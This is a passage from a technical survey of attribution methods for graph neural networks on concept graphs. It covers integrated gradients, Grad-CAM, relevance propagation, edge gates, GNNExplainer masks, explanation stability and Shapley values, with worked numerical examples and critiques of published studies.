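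The method keeps the sign. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) lists sensitivity, completeness and symmetry as its other properties relative to a baseline. Symmetry means that two inputs with interchangeable roles get equal scores if their values and baselines are equal. Completeness also provides a practical check, because if the scores do not sum to the change in output, the steps were too coarse.

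For the two-concept network, the baseline is zero for both concepts. The relation could also count as an input, but here it stays fixed at 1. When both concepts have strength $\alpha$, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The slope with respect to each concept is 0 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 1 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each concept therefore scores 0.5, and the scores sum to 1, which equals the change in output from the baseline.

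The drawback is that the score depends on inputs that never occur, such as a fire engine whose concepts all have 30% of their normal strength. Matuszek and colleagues traced an attribution error to this cause in a network that detects a particular group of atoms. In one molecule, a nitrogen atom has four carbon neighbours, one of which does not belong to the group. The network classifies the molecule correctly with or without that carbon, because it has one internal route for three neighbours and another for four. The unit that detects four neighbours computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$ along the path, with $\alpha$ cubed because sender, receiver and bond all scale with it. This unit stays at zero until $\alpha$ is about 0.91. Just above that point, the output depends steeply on the extra carbon, and integrated gradients scores it higher than two atoms that do belong to the group. The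 method ranked the atoms imperfectly in about 15% of the molecules containing this group.

Matuszek and colleagues also built two networks that detect the same simpler group, a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen. The networks give identical outputs on real molecules, but the second passes redundant messages through extra layers. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for the first network, but in only 7.6% of molecules for the second. This is a particular concern for a surrogate such as the one Ge and colleagues train, because integrated gradients averages gradients over scaled-down inputs, such as one with every concept vector at 30% strength, and nothing in the surrogate's training controls how it behaves on them.

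### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation on graphs

Jaume, Pati and colleagues, in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, adapt two methods from image networks to graphs of cell nuclei in breast tissue. For Grad-CAM, they first give each feature $k$ in layer $l$ a weight, which is its average gradient over all the nodes $V$. They then multiply each node's features by these weights:

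$$w_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{n\in V}\frac{\partial y}{\partial H_{n,k}^{(l)}}, \qquad L(l,v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^{(l)} H_{v,k}^{(l)}\Big)$$

$H_{n,k}^{(l)}$ is the value of feature $k$ at node $n$ in layer $l$. The last step averages the scores over all layers of the GNN to make them smoother. Grad-CAM needs no baseline, but its ReLU turns every negative score into zero, so a concept that counts against the class looks the same as one that has no effect. The scores also don't add up to the output.

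The shared weights are a more serious problem for concept graphs than the missing sign. If the readout averages the final vectors, as Hossain and colleagues' does, every node has the same gradient at the last layer, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. Ge and colleagues' readout concatenates the vectors instead, so the same feature can count for the class in the ladder's slot and against it in the wheel's. Grad-CAM would then score both concepts with the same averaged weight, which would be wrong for both.

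Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and distributes it backwards. At each layer, the relevance $R_j$ of a unit $j$ passes to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. The rule that Jaume and colleagues print is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{f_i\,|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k f_k\,|w_{kj}|}\,R_j,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight into unit $j$. They treat message passing as one more layer, with a weight of 1 from a node to itself and $1/|\mathcal{N}(i)|$ for each neighbour. Relevance can therefore travel back along the messages to the nodes that sent them.

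Each unit passes on exactly the score it received, so the scores add up to the class score. This satisfies completeness only if the output at the baseline is zero. In the two-concept network, $x_1$ and $e\cdot x_2$ contribute equal amounts, so each concept gets 0.5 and the threshold gets nothing.

Other rules for distributing relevance can produce negative scores. Jaume and colleagues wanted only positive contributions, so they chose what they call the $z^+$ rule. That rule normally sets negative weights to zero, but their formula uses absolute values instead. If a unit computes $3a - b$ with $a = b = 1$, the usual rule assigns the whole output of 2 to $a$. With absolute values, $a$ gets 1.5 and $b$ gets 0.5, although $b$ lowered the output. They observed that relevance propagation kept most of the nuclei in a tissue graph as important, which is unsurprising because their formula gives every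 active input with a nonzero weight a positive share.

| Method | Keeps the sign | Scores add up to | Baseline | Two-concept example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | No | Nothing in particular | None | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | The change in output, if the network is linear | Zero, implicitly | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | The change in output | The researcher chooses it | 0.5 and 0.5 from zero |
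| Grad-CAM on graphs | No, positive only | Nothing in particular | None | 1 and 1 at the input |
| Relevance propagation, positive rule | No, positive only | The output | None | 0.5 and 0.5 |

### What zero means for a concept vector

Integrated gradients explains the difference in output between an input and a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the scores even when their total stays the same. In the two-concept network, let $x_1$ represent a ladder and $x_2$ a wheel. The output is zero at each of the following baselines, so the scores sum to one in every case.

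| Baseline | Ladder | Wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wheel at full strength, no ladder | 1 | 0 |
| Ladder at half strength, no wheel | 0.33 | 0.67 |

All three rows are correct. The two concepts contribute equally when the baseline is an empty picture. The ladder accounts for everything when the baseline is an ordinary car, which already has wheels. A score for "the ladder" is therefore incomplete without its baseline.

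The meaning of a zero vector depends on how the graph was built. In Hossain and colleagues' system, a concept gets a zero vector when no patch matches it well enough, so zero means "not found in the image". But a node with a zero vector still differs from a missing node. The attention coefficients entering a node sum to one, and a neighbour with a zero vector takes up part of that sum, which weakens the messages from the others. Hossain and colleagues write that when all concepts are absent, confidence falls towards chance, which is one half for two classes. In that case, integrated gradients from this baseline would distribute only the probability above roughly one half.

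Ge and colleagues represent an undetected concept with a small constant when they train their surrogate, so that constant would be a more natural baseline than zero. But they mask one detected concept at a time during training, so a baseline without any concepts is probably still unlike the surrogate's training inputs.

Matuszek and colleagues show that a poorly chosen zero baseline can make attribution fail. In their main networks, an atom with a zero vector can neither send nor receive messages, so setting an atom to zero amounts to removing it. They then built another network, in a more common GNN design, that detects fluorine bonded to another atom together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. This network represents oxygen by a zero vector. Integrated gradients from zero gives the oxygen no credit because its vector equals the baseline, and gradient times input gives it none either, even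 though the class requires that oxygen. Neither method ranked all the atoms correctly in any of 9,999 molecules.

The atom next to the fluorine also got no credit, even though its vector is often not zero, so the oxygen vector was not the only cause. That atom has to be there to receive the fluorine's message, but its own features add nothing to the score. A concept could play the same role in a concept graph, and scores computed from its features would not show this.

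A baseline of zero does not suit some graphs. Lux, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, represent the retina as a graph of vessel segments and the areas between them, with features such as length, curvature and area. A vessel of zero length would not be a neutral baseline. They use integrated gradients and set each node's baseline to the mean of the nearest training nodes of the same type. The scores then measure how a vessel differs from comparable vessels, not what its presence adds to the prediction. This suits a doctor looking for abnormal vessels, but an important vessel that looks typical will score close to zero.

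*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the straight line does not exist in a discrete graph, and instead follows the shortest path through the graph from a distant node to the one being explained. This would add little for a fully connected concept graph, where every other concept is one step away, so no node is the most distant and the path has no intermediate points. The straight line is at least well defined while the edges stay fixed, since the GNN accepts any vectors, but it is doubtful whether half a ladder vector means anything.

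### Scores read after message passing

Ge and colleagues also multiply gradients by activations, but they do it at the end of the GNN:

$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial G^i(h_i)}, \qquad s_i = \boldsymbol{\alpha}_i^{\top} G^i(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the concept graph for class $i$, and $G^i(h_i)$ contains the final vectors of its nodes and edges. The formula gives one number for the whole graph, and the part of the sum that comes from a concept's final vector is presumably that concept's score. He and colleagues reuse the formula. If a single linear layer follows these vectors and $y^c$ is the score before normalisation, the scores are complete, because the products add up to the class score minus a constant. If there are nonlinear layers between the vectors and $y^c$, the sum can differ from that total.

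But the final vectors no longer belong to single concepts. Take two concepts with strengths $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 4$. The second sends a message to the first, and the readout uses only the first node:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 5, \qquad h_2 = x_2 = 4, \qquad \text{score} = h_1 = 5$$

| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation at the final layer | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 4 | 5 |
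| Grad-CAM at the final layer | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

At the final layer, the first concept gets all the credit, although four fifths of the score came from the second. The first two rows both add up to 5, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem. Grad-CAM has a different problem: it averages the two nodes' gradients, 1 and 0, and uses 0.5 for both. The second node gets some credit only because of this averaging, since the readout does not use its final vector.

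Integrated gradients from a zero baseline and relevance propagation both give 1 and 4 here, because they trace the calculation back to the input. Scores for the surrogate of Ge and colleagues could also be traced back to the input, with a slightly longer backward pass.

In practice, this matters more when more of a node's final vector comes from its neighbours. That share could be large after several rounds of message passing in a fully connected graph. When the wheel of a misclassified fire engine gets a negative score, the cause could be the wheel itself or information passed to its node from the grill and ladder nodes, and we can't tell which from the successful repairs.

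### The fetal ultrasound classifier

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared three gradient methods on one concept graph. Their GNN classifies mid-pregnancy ultrasound images as standard abdominal, thalamic or femoral views, or as none of these. The concepts are the structures sonographers use to recognise each standard view.

| View | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Abdominal | Stomach bubble, umbilical vein, spine |
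| Thalamic | Cavity of the septum pellucidum, left thalamus, right thalamus |
| Femoral | Femur, metaphysis |

The system finds the concepts by cutting the scan into superpixels and using a Grad-CAM heatmap of the image network to exclude irrelevant regions. For the abdominal and thalamic views, a segmentation model first outlines the abdomen or head, which is roughly an ellipse. The system then uses medical knowledge to decide where to look for each structure. The umbilical vein and the spine lie near the long axis of the abdomen, and the stomach bubble is a dark oval near the short axis. The node vectors come from a trained CNN, and each edge encodes the relative position of two structures. The GNN's layers have the same form as those of Ge and colleagues.

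Wang and colleagues used images from two hospitals. They divided the first hospital's 5,286 images into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of 7:2:1, and used the second hospital's 230 images only for testing. With features from MobileNetV2, the GNN correctly classified 96.17% of the test set and 85.00% of the second hospital's images. The highest accuracies were 96.74% on the test set, with features from DenseNet121, and 85.39% at the second hospital, with features from ResNet34. The concept scores that Wang and colleagues show for MobileNetV2 come from the second hospital, where that GNN misclassifies 15% of the images.

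Their accuracy tables contain several contradictions. One table's caption attributes near-perfect CNN results to the second hospital, but the text attributes such results to the test set and describes lower ones for the second hospital. The text is more plausible, so the captions are probably swapped. The F1 and AUC columns in the GNN tables also seem to be swapped. MobileNetV2 has a precision of 95.81% and a recall of 95.56%, so its F1, which combines the two, should be close to both, but the F1 column lists 99.81% and the AUC column 95.68%. The text also describes ResNet34's accuracy at the second hospital as poor compared with MobileNetV2's, although it is slightly higher in the table. If the captions are swapped, the MobileNetV2 image network made no errors on the test set and its GNN made about 20, so the two networks disagreed on about 20 images.

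Wang and colleagues applied sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM to the GNN. They describe sensitivity analysis as the squared norm of the gradient, but the formula they print is gradient times activation, which, unlike a squared norm, can be negative. They report taking these gradients for each layer, so the mixing problem may also affect the scores.

Their formula for integrated gradients does not specify whether the other concepts move along the path or stay at full strength, and they do not state the baseline. If the others stay at full strength, each score is the effect of removing one concept. In the two-concept network, that effect is 1 for each concept, so the scores would again sum to 2.

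The three methods ranked the concepts nearly the same way for the abdominal and thalamic views, with small differences in the scores. For the abdominal view, all three emphasised the spine and a structure abbreviated as "US", which must be the umbilical vein. Only Grad-CAM picked out the stomach bubble. Five doctors judged the explanations clinically useful.

The agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right, because the methods are closely related. Gradient times activation uses the slope at the input, integrated gradients the average slope along a path, and Grad-CAM the average slope over the nodes. Each multiplies this slope by the concept's features or by their difference from a baseline. If the network is close to linear between a zero baseline and the image, the first two give nearly the same result, whether or not the concepts are well chosen. All three methods also depend on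 the same GNN and the same superpixels, so errors in either affect all three. With only three concepts in the graph, the methods could also agree by chance, since three random rankings would have the same top two concepts one time in nine.

Matuszek and colleagues report a case in which related methods make the same mistake. They measured how often an explainer ranks an atom that matters above one that doesn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a network whose readout takes the maximum over all atoms, gradient magnitude, gradient times input and integrated gradients all scored 0.870. If a molecule contains several copies of the target group, the maximum passes the gradient back to only one of them, so all three methods fail to identify the rest.

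Matuszek and colleagues then replaced the maximum with a readout that becomes flat once the network has detected the group. The network still classified the molecules correctly, but the agreement disappeared. Across all 14 networks, gradient magnitude and gradient times input fell to 0.500, while integrated gradients averaged 0.999. Matuszek and colleagues caution that hand-built networks show only that such failures can happen, not how common they are in trained networks.

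The methods' different scores for the stomach bubble are more informative than their agreement, because the scores cannot all be right if each is meant to measure the concept's contribution. Grad-CAM's higher score is plausible, since sonographers look for all three structures in the abdominal view, but that does not show that the GNN uses the stomach bubble. Grad-CAM can give a high score to a node that the readout does not use, as the example with 2.5 and 2 shows, so the GNN may not use the bubble at all. Alternatively, the GNN may use it and the other two methods may score it too low. The bubble is a dark, almost featureless patch, and if its vector is close to zero, any method that multiplies by that vector will give it a low score. Removing the bubble from the graph and recording the change in the GNN's output would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but Wang and colleagues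 report no deletion test.

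## Scoring the relations between concepts

A concept enters a graph network as one vector, and the gradient methods score that vector. A relation is harder to score because it can take three forms. In VRX, the edge from the wheel to the ladder has a feature, which holds the positions of the two patches; a weight, which is the ladder's trained dependency on the wheel; and a message, which the network computes from the wheel's vector, the weight and the positions. Moving the wheel changes the feature and the message but not the weight. Replacing the wheel with a hose reel in the same place changes only the message. A score for "the relation between wheel and ladder" could refer to any of the three, and the edge carries a new message in each of VRX's three layers.

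### Learned weights and attention coefficients

The relation score that takes the least computation is a coefficient already in the network. Ge and colleagues use their dependency weights as relation scores. They conclude that two concepts are the most discriminating for the fire engine class because these concepts' outgoing edges have large weights.

A large weight does not necessarily have a large effect. A weight of 2 on a value of 0.1 produces a smaller message than a weight of 0.5 on a value of 4. The size of the weights is also partly arbitrary. Doubling every dependency weight and halving the matrix that multiplies the senders' vectors leaves all of VRX's outputs unchanged, so the weights can at most be compared with one another.

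Attention coefficients adapt to each image, which removes one limitation of VRX's weights. But the coefficients entering a node sum to one, which creates another problem. If three concepts send identical messages, the receiver gets the same average whatever the coefficients are. Swapping a coefficient of 0.9 on one edge with 0.05 on another would not change this average.

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) raises two further objections. The first is that a network that labels individual nodes has one attention value per edge, although the edge may matter for one node's label and not for another's. This does not apply to concept graphs, where the whole graph gets a single label. The second is that an edge has a coefficient in every layer, and a direct neighbour can also be a neighbour at two steps, so it is unclear which coefficient to use. This objection applies fully to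 concept graphs. In a fully connected graph of three or more concepts, every concept is both a direct and a two-step neighbour of every other. Ying and colleagues averaged the coefficients over all layers to get an attention score they could compare with their own method.

*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) multiplies the attention coefficients along each route through the layers instead of averaging them over layers. Suppose the edge from wheel to ladder has a coefficient of 0.9 in the first layer, and the edge from ladder to grill has a coefficient of 0.1 in the second. Information from the wheel then reaches the grill along this route with a weight of only 0.09. The paper reports substantially better explanations with this kind of adjustment and concludes that attention networks are "highly explainable" when their coefficients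 are read properly. The adjustment corrects the error from averaging over layers, but a product of coefficients still contains no information about the messages themselves.

Some networks learn a separate mask as part of the model. In *Decoding Functional Networks for Visual Categories via GNNs*, Karmi, Avidan and Riklin Raviv (2026) predict whether a person was looking at sports, food or vehicles from a graph of correlations between brain regions. Their network multiplies each correlation by a trained mask value between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the connection's importance. This value is the same for all images and all three classes, so it cannot show which class a connection supports. Even a connection with a mask value of 1 has no effect in a graph where the two regions are uncorrelated.

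### Gradients on an edge gate

To measure an effect on the output, one can attach a gate to each edge. A gate is a number $g_{ji}$ that multiplies the message from concept $j$ to concept $i$. It equals 1 in the actual graph, and 0 represents an absent relation. The methods for scoring concepts then carry over:

$$\text{gradient} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial g_{ji}}\bigg|_{g_{ji}=1}, \qquad \text{integrated gradient} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial g_{ji}}\,dg_{ji} = y(g_{ji}=1) - y(g_{ji}=0)$$

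Because the gate's actual value is 1, gradient times input equals the gradient. When only one gate varies, integrated gradients gives exactly the effect of suppressing the message, which can be computed with two runs of the network. If all the gates vary together, the method divides their joint effect among the relations.

In VRX, the gate has to multiply the whole message, because a gate on the dependency weight alone would remove the wheel's features but still pass on the positions. In an attention network, closing a gate after the coefficients are computed suppresses the message, while deleting the edge before they are computed lets the other coefficients grow, so the two scores can differ.

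*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows when an edge's gradient score equals the effect of removing that edge. The two are equal if the network is linear and each edge has a separate gate in each layer. The scores within any one layer then add up to the output, so adding the scores from all layers of a three-layer network would give three times the output. The proof uses a network in which nodes keep none of their own vectors from one layer to the next. In VRX, however, nodes keep part of their vectors, so part of the output never passes through an edge.

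When all layers share one gate per edge, the slope of the output with respect to a gate can differ from the effect of removing that edge, even without nonlinear functions. In three layers, information can travel from the wheel to the ladder, back to the wheel and to the ladder again, passing the wheel-to-ladder gate twice. If this were the only route that mattered and it contributed 1, the output would be $y = g^2$. The slope at $g = 1$ is 2, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 1.

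In nonlinear networks, even the sign of a slope can be unreliable. He, Rafiey and colleagues varied the gates between 1 and 0 and recorded the slopes. Almost all slopes changed sign in networks that label whole graphs, as concept-graph classifiers do, compared with only a small percentage in networks that label single nodes. Two of the three whole-graph datasets were molecular and none contained concept graphs, but the result is a good reason not to judge a relation only by its slope at full strength.

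Karmi and colleagues also compute gradient times input on the correlations themselves, separately for each class. Unlike their mask, this score takes the correlation's strength into account. They then take absolute values, so the score does not show whether a connection counts for or against "food".

### One output and two lists of scores

In the two-concept network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + e\cdot x_2 - 1)$, and both concepts and the relation have the value 1. If the concepts stay fixed and the relation grows from 0 to 1, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + e - 1) = e$, which also grows from 0 to 1, so the relation scores 1. If the relation stays fixed and the concepts grow, each concept scores 0.5, as in the earlier calculation.

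The third option is to move the two concepts and the relation together. When all three equal $\alpha$, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha + \alpha^2 - 1)$, which is zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.62. Above that, the slope is 1 for the first concept and $\alpha$ for both the second concept and the relation. Integrating these slopes gives the last row of the table.

| What moves from zero | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Relation | Sum |
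|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts | 0.5 | 0.5 | held at 1 | 1 |
| The relation | held at 1 | held at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 |

Each row fully explains the same single unit of output. If a researcher scores the concepts in one run and the relation in another, then shows both in one picture, the scores add up to 2 instead of 1, and the relation wrongly appears to matter as much as the two concepts combined. Its score of 1 means that when both concepts are present, removing the relation makes the output disappear. Removing the second concept would also make the output disappear.

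Scoring all three together avoids the double count, but how the credit is divided is then a matter of convention. The second concept and the relation get equal scores because they appear only as a product and change by the same amount from zero. Anyone who draws a concept graph should therefore state whether its node and edge scores were calculated together or separately.

### The message missing from VRX's relation scores

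VRX scores concepts and relations in one calculation, so it does not count the output twice in this way. Its relation scores have a different problem, which one can infer from the published architecture.

Ge and colleagues multiply the final vector of a class graph by its gradient and colour every node and edge by its contribution. They give no separate formula for edges. The vector's 188 numbers match four node blocks of 32 and twelve edge blocks of 5, so an edge's score is presumably the sum of the products in its own block.

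According to the paper's equations, an edge block never receives anything from the nodes:

$$\mathbf{r}_{ji}^{(0)} = [x_j,\, y_j,\, x_i,\, y_i], \qquad \mathbf{r}_{ji}^{(l+1)} = W_4\,\mathbf{r}_{ji}^{(l)}$$

An edge's feature starts as the coordinates of two patches, and each layer multiplies it by a trained matrix. The message from a wheel to a ladder, for example, goes into the ladder's node block, so VRX credits its effect to the ladder. The score for the relation covers only what the positions add directly at the readout, and leaves out the wheel's features, the dependency weight and the effect of the positions on the message. Yet Ge and colleagues describe these scores as covering both the spatial relation and the dependency between two concepts.

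Suppose the ladder's node contributes 3, of which 1 comes from the ladder itself and 2 from the wheel's message, and the edge block contributes another 0.5. VRX would give the ladder 3 and the relation 0.5. If the calculation were linear, a gate that multiplied both the message and the edge block would give the relation 2.5.

One of the paper's experiments fits this reading. Ge and colleagues replaced a good patch in a picture of an ambulance with a worse patch of the same concept, and report that the contributions of the structure stayed the same. The new patch was in the same place, so the coordinates had not changed. But the score also fell for a second concept, whose patch had not been altered. This is expected if the new patch sent a different message and VRX credited that message to the node that received it. The paper presents the experiment as proof that VRX is sensitive to visual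 changes, but it shows equally well that VRX's relation scores hardly depend on what a relation transmits.

It is unclear whether the ReLU and normalisation step that the appendix lists after each layer apply to the edges. It is also unclear how many layers the readout has, since the main text describes several and the appendix lists only one. If the readout has several layers, or the class score is a probability, the gradient for an edge block could vary with the rest of the image, but the block would still not contain the message.

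Whether the edge blocks use ReLU also affects whether their scores can describe relations. If the blocks are linear and the readout is a single layer, the twelve relation scores add up to a weighted sum of eight coordinates, two for each patch, plus a constant. A low wheel and a high ladder can each raise this sum, but only separately. Raising the wheel would lower the sum by the same amount wherever the ladder was, so the scores would not describe a relation between them. The ladder's height also appears in six of the twelve edge blocks, and training could place its effect in any of them. Two surrogates with identical outputs could therefore colour different relations. With ReLU on the edges, a block could respond to the two positions jointly, but the ladder's height would still appear in six blocks.

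### Learned masks

Masks approach the problem from the other side. Instead of measuring the effect of each relation, a program searches for a small set of relations that is enough to preserve the prediction. GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced, is the best-known method of this kind. It looks for the subgraph $G_S$ that has the greatest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

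$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained network is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task is to find a subgraph that makes the network's prediction as certain as possible. GNNExplainer can learn a mask over node features at the same time, but that mask is omitted here.

A large graph has far too many subgraphs to try, so Ying and colleagues replace the choice between keeping and dropping an edge with a number between 0 and 1. They also replace the average prediction over many random subgraphs with the prediction for one average graph. This step is justified only if the network is convex. They acknowledge that neural networks are not, and rely on the finding that the results were good in their experiments. In practice the program minimises

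$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) + \alpha \sum_{(j,i)} \omega_{ji} + \beta H(\Omega), \qquad \omega_{ji} = \sigma(M_{ji}),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $A$ is the matrix of edges, and $M$ contains one trainable number per edge. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns that number into a mask value $\omega_{ji}$, and $\Omega$ is the set of all mask values. The optimisation runs as follows:

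1. The program freezes the GNN and gives every edge a starting mask value.
2. It multiplies each edge by its mask value and runs the GNN.
3. It computes the loss. The $\alpha$ term charges for every edge that remains, and the $\beta$ term charges for values near one half, which pushes the mask towards a clear yes or no.
4. It adjusts the mask by gradient descent and repeats, for 100 to 300 rounds in the original experiments.
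5. It discards edges with low values. For whole graphs, the original version then keeps only the largest connected piece.

The two-concept network shows how the size penalty affects the result. When both concepts are 1, the class score equals the relation's mask value $\omega$. If the class probability is the sigmoid of that score and $\beta$ is zero, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\omega) + \alpha\omega$.

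| Size penalty $\alpha$ | Best mask value | Effect of removing the relation on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The relation has the same effect on the output in all three rows. Its mask value depends on whether that effect outweighs the penalty for keeping the edge, which the researcher sets. Ying and colleagues used a penalty of 0.005. A mask value of 0.9 therefore does not represent nine tenths of any quantity, and mask values do not add up to the output.

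Masks also drop evidence against a class. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that if an edge's slope is positive at every mask value, the unpenalised optimum is 1, and if it is negative throughout, the optimum is 0. An edge that counts against the class therefore gets the same value as an irrelevant edge removed by the size penalty. In their test on a network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, GNNExplainer's masks had a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means identical up to scale) with the masks from a simple rule that keeps every edge with a clearly positive gradient. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class recovered the negative evidence. For a misclassified fire engine, a single run for "fire engine" could not show that the wheel's position counted against that class. The proof does not cover cases where slopes change sign, which are common when a network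 labels whole graphs.

Concept graphs may not need this kind of search. Four concepts with edges in both directions have twelve edges and 4,096 possible sets of edges, few enough to run all of them through a small GNN. That would also avoid fractional relations, which may never have appeared in the network's training. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes a related mismatch in networks that produce their own masks, most of which sample edges as present or absent during training but use fractional values afterwards. A mask on VRX's messages, whether fractional or not, would not change the twelve position blocks in the readout.

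Two well-known variants change the scope of the mask. PGExplainer keeps the mutual-information objective but uses a parameterised model to explain more than one instance. GraphMask trains gates that erase unnecessary edges separately in each layer, so a relation can matter in one round of message passing and not in the next.

### Repeating the explanation

Gradient methods give the same scores every time for the same network and input, but a learned mask can depend on its random starting values. If either of two relations is enough to preserve the prediction, keeping only one lowers the size penalty, and which one is kept can depend on the starting values.

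In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) reran explainers on the same networks and inputs. They scaled each list of edge scores to length one and defined stability as 1 minus half the distance between two lists. Across four types of task, average stability was 0.96 to 0.99 for GNNExplainer, 0.80 to 0.89 for GraphMask and 1.00 for the gradient methods. All the tasks concerned single nodes or edges, not whole graphs.

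These values are less reassuring than they look, because a mask can score high even if it hardly distinguishes between edges. On a graph with many edges, two masks of random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65. Two masks of random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 would score about 0.92, although their rankings of the edges would be unrelated. A repeatable mask may also be unfaithful to the model. In the same benchmark, GNNExplainer's ranking of edges did little better than a random order when the edges were removed one by one.

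*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) ran GNNExplainer five times, counted how many of the selected edges differed between runs, and called the results unstable. This need not contradict the high values in the benchmark, because a small change in a mask value can move an edge across the selection threshold. The count of changed edges is the more relevant measure for a picture that shows only the top few relations.

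Retraining the network adds another source of variation. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GNNs to distinguish two families of random graphs that differ mainly in how their connections are distributed among the nodes. All the networks reached 100% accuracy. But GNNExplainer's importance scores, which were for node features rather than relations, changed with the architecture, the size of the vectors and the random seed. A node's number of connections was often not the top feature. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov could not tell whether the networks had learned different solutions or GNNExplainer had found different masks.

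The same experiment would be easier to interpret with a surrogate. One could train VRX's surrogate several times on the outputs of one unchanged Xception and compare the relation scores, which involve no random mask. Any differences would have to come from the surrogates rather than from Xception. Ge and colleagues report no such comparison, but differences are likely because the edge blocks contain duplicated coordinates.

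### The direction of a relation

Many graph networks treat edges as undirected, and researchers often convert directed graphs to fit them. Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, measured how this conversion affects explanations. They built graphs in which the direction of some edges matters and the edges that determine the label are known. They scored explainers by AUC, the probability that an explainer ranks an edge that determines the label above one that does not. Random ranking would score 0.5. Keeping the directions raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.793 to 0.914 on one dataset and from 0.777 to 0.905 on another. PGExplainer improved by similar amounts. On graphs without meaningful directions, the changes were small.

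Sun and colleagues trained a new GNN for each version of the graph, so part of the gain may come from the network learning the task differently. The experiment supports keeping directions throughout, but it does not show how much an explainer loses if someone merges them only when drawing the picture.

For concept graphs, the more likely mistake is merging the scores of the two directed edges between a pair of concepts. VRX has two edges between the wheel and the ladder, with separate dependency weights. Both contain the same four coordinates in a different order, because "the wheel is below the ladder" and "the ladder is above the wheel" describe the same arrangement. But their messages differ, since one takes the wheel's features to the ladder's node and the other takes the ladder's features to the wheel's. If one direction scored 0.8 and the other −0.7, a single line labelled with their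 sum, 0.1, would make the relation look unimportant, while an average of the absolute values would hide their opposite signs. Drawing two arrows with separate scores avoids both errors, provided the caption explains that the arrows show the flow of information in the network, not anything visible in the photograph.

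## Scoring concepts and relations by removing them

A gradient describes how the output responds to a small change in a concept or relation. A program can instead remove the concept or relation, rerun the network and record how far the class score falls. The result is easy to state, for example that removing the ladder lowers the score for "fire engine" by a certain amount. But the size of the drop depends on which other concepts and relations are present and on what the program puts in the ladder's place.

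### Leave-one-out removal

The simplest procedure removes one part at a time and keeps all the others. *From Priors to Predictions* applies this leave-one-out removal to the edges of GNNs that solve visual puzzles made of coloured tiles. One puzzle requires completing a pattern by rotating one of its elements. In a GNN that solved it, which had edges between all pairs of tiles, the long diagonal edges mattered most. Another GNN, which had edges only between neighbouring tiles, reproduced the common human mistake of mirroring the element instead of rotating it. It depended most on short horizontal edges. The scores are plausible because they fit both rules. In a fully connected graph, though, information can travel between two tiles by many routes, and an edge will score close to zero if the same information also arrives by another route.

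In the two-concept network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + e\cdot x_2 - 1)$, with every part set to 1, removing either concept or the relation lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each of the three parts therefore scores 1, and the scores sum to 3 although the output is only 1. Each score correctly describes the effect of removing that part, but the scores are not shares of the output.

### Shapley values and the choice of players

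The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages the effect of a part over all combinations of the other parts. The parts are the players, and $\nu(T)$ is the network's output when only the players in the set $T$ are present. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, the value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(T\cup\{i\}) - \nu(T)\big].$$

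The difference in brackets is what player $i$ adds to the set $T$. If the players join one by one in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $T$ join before $i$. The value is therefore the average of what $i$ adds when it joins, taken over all possible orders.

*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. A player that never changes the output gets a score of zero. Two interchangeable players get the same score. If one model is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The scores are also complete, meaning they sum to the difference between the output with all players present and the output with none. These properties determine the scores only after a researcher has chosen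 the players and decided what input the network receives when some are absent.

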